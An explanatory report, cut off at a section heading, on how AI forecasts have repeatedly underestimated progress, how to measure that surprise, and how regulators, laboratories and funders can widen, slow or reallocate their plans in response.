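# How institutions should change their plans after being surprised by AI progress

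## What is a surprise in AI forecasting, and what can an institution do about one?

AI forecasting means predicting, usually with probabilities, what AI systems will be able to do by a given date and what will follow. Regulators, AI laboratories and research funders all plan with such forecasts, even when the forecasts are only unstated assumptions. Many have been wrong, mostly because AI progressed faster than predicted, leaving institutions with plans suited to slower progress.

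One well-documented forecasting miss concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament, held between June and October 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run, usually geopolitical, questions. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) traces the superforecasters to a four-year experiment for a US intelligence research agency, in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers picked out the top 2% of their volunteers.

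The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A Google DeepMind model reached that level in July 2025, solving five of the six problems within the contest's 4.5-hour limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The contest's coordinators graded the answers and awarded 35 of 42 points. About 8% of the human contestants win gold.

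For planning purposes, a surprise is an outcome that a recorded forecast had given a low probability. Without the record, people can only say that they feel surprised, and their memories of what they expected are poor evidence.

### How to read a forecast

A probabilistic forecast is a numerical prediction about a question whose answer will eventually be known. For a yes-or-no question, the prediction is a probability. For a quantity, forecasters usually give a median, which they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, and a prediction interval, which is a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome.

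*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) provides a worked example. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI testing organisation METR, predicted how long a software task the best AI system would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. She therefore expected a result outside the 15 to 40 hour range two times in five, so such a result would have been quite ordinary.

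A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. About one in 43 of the events to which such a forecaster gives 2.3% will happen, and when one does, the forecast will look like a blunder. If the forecaster gives 2.3% to thirty unrelated events, there is an even chance that at least one of them happens. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, so even perfectly calibrated participants should have expected some of their forecasts to look badly wrong.

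Showing that a forecaster is badly calibrated takes a series of forecasts, preferably about unrelated things. But someone who underrates the general pace of AI progress will miss on mathematics, coding and exam questions all at once, and those misses are closer to one mistake than to three. The superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad was not isolated, since they also gave low probabilities to what happened on three other AI tests. For the largest questions, there is no such series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by its human authors, notes that nobody has a track record at predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it has not arrived. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people.

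### Putting a number on surprise

The usual measure of surprise is log2(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An event with probability one half, such as a fair coin landing heads, carries 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. The Olympiad result carried log2(1/0.023) = 5.4 bits for the superforecasters, a surprise between that of five and six heads in a row. It carried 3.5 bits for the experts, 1.9 fewer, because they had given it 3.7 times as much probability.

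Confident mistakes score badly on this scale, but so does constant hedging. A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance scores 0.03 bits if it doesn't happen and 5.4 bits if it does. Over many such questions, a calibrated forecaster averages about 0.16 bits per question, while someone who answers 50% to everything scores 1 bit every time.

When a forecast is about a quantity, any exact value had a tiny probability beforehand, so it makes sense to score surprise by the probability of a result at least that extreme. Cotra's January forecast gave a 20% chance to anything above 40 hours, so a result just above 40 would be 2.3 bits of surprise. By early March, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative, because a model released in February had already been measured at about 12 hours, and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would exceed 100. If the upper half of the January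 forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave about a 1% chance to a result that high, which would be nearly 7 bits.

The measurements so far have not shown that surprise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison loose, but 27 hours is much closer to the forecast Cotra abandoned than to the one that replaced it.

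The size of a surprise also depends on the date of the forecast. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's earlier systems solved four Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, though experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems needed two to three days of computation. Anyone who updated their forecast that summer had good reason to put the probability of a gold medal well above 2.3%. An institution that updated its forecasts every year would have had a year's notice of the gold medal and fewer bits of surprise when it came.

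### The instruments behind the forecasts

Most short-run AI forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. The leading models' scores then clustered in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguished between them. Researchers call this saturation, and it happens because a single benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains. A high score can also overstate a model's practical ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark but may still be unable to build a working application.

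The time horizon, which Cotra forecast, is an attempt at a scale that does not run out so fast. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software and research, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have one of roughly an hour at 80%.

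Planners easily misread these figures. One of the method's main developers warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that one can delegate tasks of that length, since some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more (METR, 2026). Horizons also differ by field, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision than for software.

The measurements are also rough. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model when Cotra made the January forecast, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval reflects uncertainty about an existing model, and forecasting future models adds more. The 12-hour estimate for another model that impressed Cotra a few weeks later falls inside it. The jump was probably real, because the errors partly cancel when two models are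 compared, but an institution should check the error bars before it concludes that the world has changed.

### Capabilities and their effects

The Olympiad gold was a surprise about a capability, meaning what an AI system can do under test. Revenue, job losses and harm are effects, which also depend on factors such as price, regulation, how quickly firms reorganise their work, and whether criminals choose to use the system. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, companies then build it into products, and finally the consequences become measurable across society. The delays between stages can be long or short. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until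 2045 could both be right.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows how much the two kinds of forecast can differ in accuracy. It compares the median predictions that 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, made at the start of 2025 with the outcomes at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, they predicted a best score of 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were also fairly close on most of the other benchmarks, though they predicted 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks where the best system reached 82%. They were far less accurate about revenue, predicting a combined annualised total of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

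So the same people were about right on capabilities that year, but much too low on one effect and much too high on another. Cotra's own forecasts in that survey were similarly mixed, somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. An institution that hears "AI is ahead of forecast" needs to ask which forecast, because a jump in test scores is weak evidence about unemployment, and revenue growth is weak evidence about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

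### What institutions plan with forecasts

Regulators use forecasts, often tacitly, when they choose what a rule covers, when it takes effect and when to review it. Rules about dangerous capabilities have to be ready before companies release a model with those capabilities. Policy on jobs can partly wait for observed effects, but retraining programmes and benefit systems need years of legislative and administrative work, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so that work has to start before the layoffs appear.

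AI laboratories schedule both the training of new models and the safety work those models will require, and the two schedules must fit together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties stronger protections to specific dangerous capabilities. If a capability arrives a year earlier than a laboratory expected, the protections scheduled for it will not be ready for another year.

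When funders set a project's budget and length, they are implicitly forecasting AI progress, even if nobody writes the forecast down. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, they would grow about 35-fold during a three-year grant. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would mean roughly thousand-fold growth over the same period. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long, but if either does, a three-year study of how people work with today's models will describe obsolete models by the time it ends.

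Publication schedules have the same problem. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment for governments, was planned as a yearly publication but needed two extra updates in the autumn of 2025 because AI capabilities had advanced too fast for that schedule.

### Three responses

An institution that has been surprised can do three things, apart from nothing.

After a surprise, an institution can widen the range of outcomes it plans for. A regulator whose rules assumed that a capability would arrive between 2029 and 2033 might check whether the rules would still work if it came in 2027. This is different from moving the central date to 2027 and planning for that. A surprise is a reason to doubt the old account of how AI progresses, but the new account may also be wrong, possibly in the other direction.

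An institution can respond to a surprise by slowing down. For a laboratory, this means postponing a training run or a release. Limiting the rate at which AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, is called pacing. A regulator can require others to delay. A funder can do little more than decline to pay for work that speeds up AI progress.

Or the institution can reallocate, which means moving money or staff from work the surprise has made less useful to work it has made more urgent.

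Institutions can combine these responses, and one is often of little use without another. A laboratory that delays a training run by two months gains little unless it also moves people onto the safety work that was behind schedule. The responses can also conflict. A funder that reacts to fast progress by putting its entire budget into projects that finish within a year has reallocated, but it is ready for fewer futures, because it now has nothing under way that would be useful if progress stalled.

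Even a large change in a forecast does not by itself settle what a ministry or a foundation should do next. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic as "very unexpected". It moved the forecast for AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to 2027. Previously, the author who expected such AI soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it depends partly on what institutions decide.

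Two institutions can accept the same forecast and rightly act differently, because they have different aims and options and can bear different amounts of risk. Some plans should stay the same after almost any change of forecast. For example, building the ability to test AI systems independently is useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Other plans were bad even before the surprise, because they would have failed in a future that the old forecast already gave a 10% chance.

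The two steps are only loosely connected, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a preparation has a fixed cost and would prevent a known loss if the event occurs. It pays on average when the probability times the loss exceeds the cost. At the superforecasters' 2.3%, the loss must be more than about 43 times the cost, and at the experts' 8.6%, more than about 12 times. An institution that switched from the first forecast to the second would nearly quadruple its probability, but it should newly adopt only preparations for which the loss is between about 12 and 43 times the cost.

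## How far off have forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, most recorded forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low. People who followed the field closely and forecast only a year ahead were often nearly right about test scores, while broader panels and longer-range forecasts missed by wide margins. In earlier decades, the best-known errors were overestimates.

### The older record

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work people do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. These examples come from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website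 that collects only predictions that have failed or are still open. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often early forecasts expected progress too soon, but the people on it were eminent and some of them were wrong by decades.

More systematic evidence begins in 2016, when Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, checked the answers six years later and concluded that the 352 respondents' forecasts of the overall pace were about right. Errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, game playing and robotics progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, and language tasks, including programming, progressed faster.

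Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, and this time the respondents did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, or from beating an expert at answering open-ended questions whose answers anyone could look up. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

### Two contests about test scores

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind predicted scores on two benchmarks a year ahead. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school math competitions. The best model had solved about 7% of them when the benchmark came out that January, and its creators had warned that bigger models alone would not improve the score much. The forecasters predicted 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

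The other benchmark was MMLU, the exam-style test on which GPT-3 had scored in the 40s. The forecasters predicted 57%, and the best model scored 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and thought most colleagues expected less progress than he did.

Steinhardt's next forecasts, published in mid-2022 for July 2023, were much more accurate. The results fell at the 41st percentile of the predicted range for MATH, where progress was slightly slower than the median forecast, and at the 66th for MMLU. Both were close to the middle of the range, but two results are a small sample.

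The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which took place later in 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The participants still underestimated AI, despite having time, incentives and well-informed opponents.

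The superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the progress that occurred on MATH, and the experts gave 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. With the Olympiad included, the Forecasting Research Institute puts the averages at 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

Part of the reason may be that both groups underestimated spending. They predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million, which Planned Obsolescence considered far too low. Larger training runs had been a major source of better models, so anyone who expected spending to stay low would probably expect slow progress too.

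The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were further off on both, perhaps because they tend to expect more of technology in general, which would also explain why their AI forecasts were closer than the superforecasters'.

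On the 38 questions, across all subjects, that had known answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend either. The comparison somewhat favors simple rules, because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

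The organisers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run dangers to trust, but it didn't. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and participants' estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A government therefore cannot decide how seriously to take the risk of human extinction by asking whoever best forecast progress on the MATH benchmark.

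### The forecasts for 2025

In the winter of 2024–25, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the survey of its readers' forecasts for 2025. The 421 respondents were unusual. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to Epoch AI, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

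Besides FrontierMath, the forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems on which human experts score 1. Their median forecast was 1.1, and the best AI score was 1.13. They predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, but the best system reached only 80.9%. They underestimated progress on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where they predicted 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. They underestimated it by even more on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

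The FrontierMath forecast was easier for people who answered the survey later. Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best score from 2% to 24%. People who answered in early December had to foresee an increase of almost 39 points, compared with 16 or 17 for those who answered in January.

Some respondents' Cybench forecasts were wrong because they reasoned from how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. The second mistake was about how companies behave, so a better understanding of AI would not have prevented it.

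A similar miss matters more to regulators. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's rating of its own models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help non-experts create such a threat. This miss was much milder than the Olympiad one, because an outcome forecast at 30% carries only 1.7 bits of surprise. Respondents also thought it more likely than not that the ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy would rise from low to medium, and both did.

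The forecast of AI company revenue was too low by almost half. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

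### The panel that began in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, in the first results, differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in expert forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The panel's median is therefore a poor summary of expert opinion.

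The panel's early forecasts about mathematics were much too low. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, looks back on forecasts he made after joining the panel in August 2025. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most members predicted. The best system had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and the best score was 94% by September 2026.

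More than six months before Todd joined the panel, readers of the AI Digest had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. They were less eminent than the panel's experts but expected much faster AI progress, which made their forecast on this question more accurate by over a year.

LEAP's coding forecast failed even faster. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one (7%), and three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two problems to the total that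 AI had ever solved. GPT-5.2 was clearly better than any single earlier model, but the jump from 7% to 33% overstates the advance for AI as a whole.

In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In less than three weeks, the longest time horizon had risen by most of the increase that the median expert and superforecaster predicted for the rest of the year.

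The experts' median forecast is almost exactly what the long-run trend implies, although the horizon had recently been doubling faster. A horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months, the average rate since 2019 according to Kwa and colleagues, reaches 3.4 hours on 31 December. Not every expert will have extrapolated the trend this way. Todd predicted 6 hours, equivalent to doubling about every four months, and in October thought that forecast was on track.

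Forecasts of revenue were again too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

### Mathematics

The largest forecasting error concerns famous unsolved problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054.

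In September 2026, AI solved one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. Another model then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* stresses how much the agents owed to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the strategy behind the proof.

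On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that is also on the list. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

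The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. A median alone does not give the probability they assigned to 2026, so it can't be used to calculate their surprise in bits. Todd put the probability at 7% by the end of 2027, so the result was a surprise of 3.8 bits. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040.

Seventeen people on the forecasting site Metaculus answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Their median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. This question is stricter than the others because it requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Someone could have been right to give 2026 a low probability on those terms and still have been astonished by what happened.

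The two proofs were part of a much broader advance. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers in which AI did a substantial part of the work and found 717 named open problems in them. Only 103 remained open, and another 93 were partially solved. Papers tend to report successes, so those numbers are a poor guide to how often AI fails when given an open problem.

A better test of that is FrontierMath's list of 49 unsolved problems. By autumn 2026 ten had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The same paper puts AI's success rate on well-defined research problems at 90%, based on the hardest tier of FrontierMath questions, which have known answers. One reason Todd gave for the low forecast was that he expected a large gap between answering such questions and having new ideas. Some gap remains, but AI has solved two of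 the most famous problems in mathematics despite it.

| Forecasters and date of forecast | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind superforecasters, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Planned Obsolescence |
| Hypermind superforecasters, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | Planned Obsolescence |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Four AI outcomes, average probability | 9.7% | All four happened | Forecasting Research Institute |
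| Tournament experts, 2022 | Four AI outcomes, average probability | 24.6% | All four happened | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |
| AI Digest readers, winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest readers | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
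| AI Digest readers | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest readers | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest readers | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest readers | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest readers | Americans naming technology as top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |
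| Todd, on the LEAP panel, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 | Todd |

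### Who did best?

In October 2026, Todd looked back over 18 months and compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months happened within six to 18 months.

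Nobody has shown that this rule also holds over longer periods, but if it does, a capability forecast to arrive in two years could take six. That is a large difference for a laboratory planning its safety work or a legislature planning a retraining scheme.

Company leaders' forecasts are also hard to score, because leaders rarely attach probabilities to what they say and someone has to decide which remarks count as forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026. The only correct one was the Olympiad gold medal. The other four, which all overestimated the speed of progress, were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. Because the site picks the most prominent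 predictions, its 20% success rate doesn't show how reliable company leaders are in general, but some of the claims it includes were wrong by much more than "slightly".

Leaders have an advantage, since they see models before the public does and decide what their companies build next. They also have a motive to exaggerate, because optimism attracts investors and staff. Progress was rapid over the past 18 months, so optimistic forecasts did well whoever made them. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will rank well over such a period, just as anyone who dismissed Minsky's forecast in 1970 would have looked wise in 1978. A ranking would also need to include things that went slowly to show that a forecaster has skill.

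AI 2027 passes that test better than most forecasts. This scenario, from the AI Futures Project, describes a very rapid path to AI that outperforms people. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it slightly too fast but still one of the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast, however, was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

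The gap between experts and superforecasters is less stable than Todd's ranking suggests. On most LEAP questions the two groups' forecasts are similar, and where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress. But by spring 2026 the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts on time horizons. Their median date for reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

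In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suggests that the superforecasters were cautious early on because people who succeed at short-run geopolitical questions learn that things usually change more slowly than one expects. Expecting slow change may serve them badly on longer questions about a fast-moving technology. Scoring also rewards that expectation for long stretches. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, a forecaster who says 0% will score better than one who says 2% until the disaster happens, which takes 50 years on average.

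Forecasts also depend on which superforecasters are asked. Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, was more bullish about transformative AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its tournament.

Trend extrapolation has arguably beaten all these groups, at least per hour of effort. It did as well as anyone in the 2022 tournament, and it has since done well at predicting progress on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extended the ForecastBench trend line had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up.

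But forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose which trend to extend and what scale to measure it on. In early 2025 Todd saw a long-run trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024, and often forecast something halfway between them, but the faster one continued. Todd also assumed that a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress at that stage looks more like a rise from 10% to 20%. A revenue forecast that used the right starting point and a generous estimate of past growth was still more than a third too low. Extrapolation goes wrong when the trend speeds up, which is the case institutions most need to know about early.

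### Is the record biased?

The misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they appear, partly because many of them share a cause. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The outcomes would then favour the experts by a factor of 65.

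At the other extreme, if the other three results were certain to come with an Olympiad gold medal, only the gold medal counts, and the factor between the groups falls from 65 to 3.7. The true factor is somewhere between those two numbers, probably much closer to 3.7.

The same caution applies to the good results for 2025. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with scores on the survey's three other benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying level of ability. Five fairly accurate forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of skill than they appear. Repeated misses in different years are more informative, because forecasters had a chance to correct themselves in between. Steinhardt did so within a year, but the forecasts of LEAP's experts were still too low in 2026, well after the Olympiad result.

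The choice of questions also affects the forecasting record. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, so forecasts tend to start near the bottom of the scale, and the best score to date can only go up. On MATH, where the best score was already about 7%, a forecast of 13% could have been at most six points too high but up to 87 points too low. This asymmetry explains why the biggest misses are underestimates, but not why underestimates are so common, since a forecaster who understood it could still choose a median with an even chance of being too high.

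Forecasting errors vary with what is being forecast. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus prize tournament on AI progress underestimated progress on benchmarks, but that this pattern did not hold for the tournament's other indicators. The 2016 survey had already found that researchers were too optimistic about robots. The forecasting record comes mostly from tests of mathematics and coding, so it is a poor guide for a transport ministry that wants to know when driverless lorries will arrive.

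People interested in fast AI progress wrote many of the questions. The AI Digest survey was meant to track a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and about half of it concerned related benchmarks. Someone mainly interested in household robots or hospital productivity would have written a different survey, which might have given a different impression of forecasters. Sempere makes the related complaint that most AI forecasting questions were never tied to a particular decision. One question in the Metaculus tournament, for instance, was how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030.

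Loose wording also makes forecasts hard to judge, because people who disagree about what was forecast will later disagree about whether it was wrong. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, each combining several developments. Its organisers reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP* argued that this misreported the responses.

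Forecasting in general has been more reliable than these errors about AI might suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about one million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that events in 12 subject areas happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied. The study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. An institution can reasonably distrust a panel's AI forecasts while relying on similar forecasts of elections or inflation.

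### Did the gains reach the economy?

AI revenue and use have grown faster than almost anyone predicted. Revenue exceeded the forecasts of the AI Digest's enthusiasts, the superforecasters and the AI 2027 scenario. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the share of people using AI nearly every day has more than doubled.

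AI's wider effects have been small so far. Todd, like most of the panel, predicted no large change in GDP or employment by now, and counts that forecast as correct. Someone who had seen only the mathematics results might have wrongly predicted a large change. Some of the AI Digest's readers made a similar error about public opinion when they expected job losses to push technology up the list of national worries during 2025.

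Cybersecurity is the clearest case of AI capabilities growing faster than their effects. AI beat the Cybench forecast by 20 points in 2025, and later models were stronger. Yet Stewart links to data showing that the number of cyber incidents has stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Defenders use the same models, companies restrict access to the most capable ones, and attacks may take time to organise or be discovered. A regulator cannot tell from the flat count which of these explains it. If defenders are keeping up, existing plans may be adequate, but if attacks are merely delayed, the regulator has less time than it might infer from the incident figures.

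## How far should a missed forecast move the next one?

How to revise the next forecast depends on why the last one was wrong. The forecaster may have started from an out-of-date figure, had bad luck, extended the wrong trend, or left out something that was speeding up progress.

### Why forecasts miss

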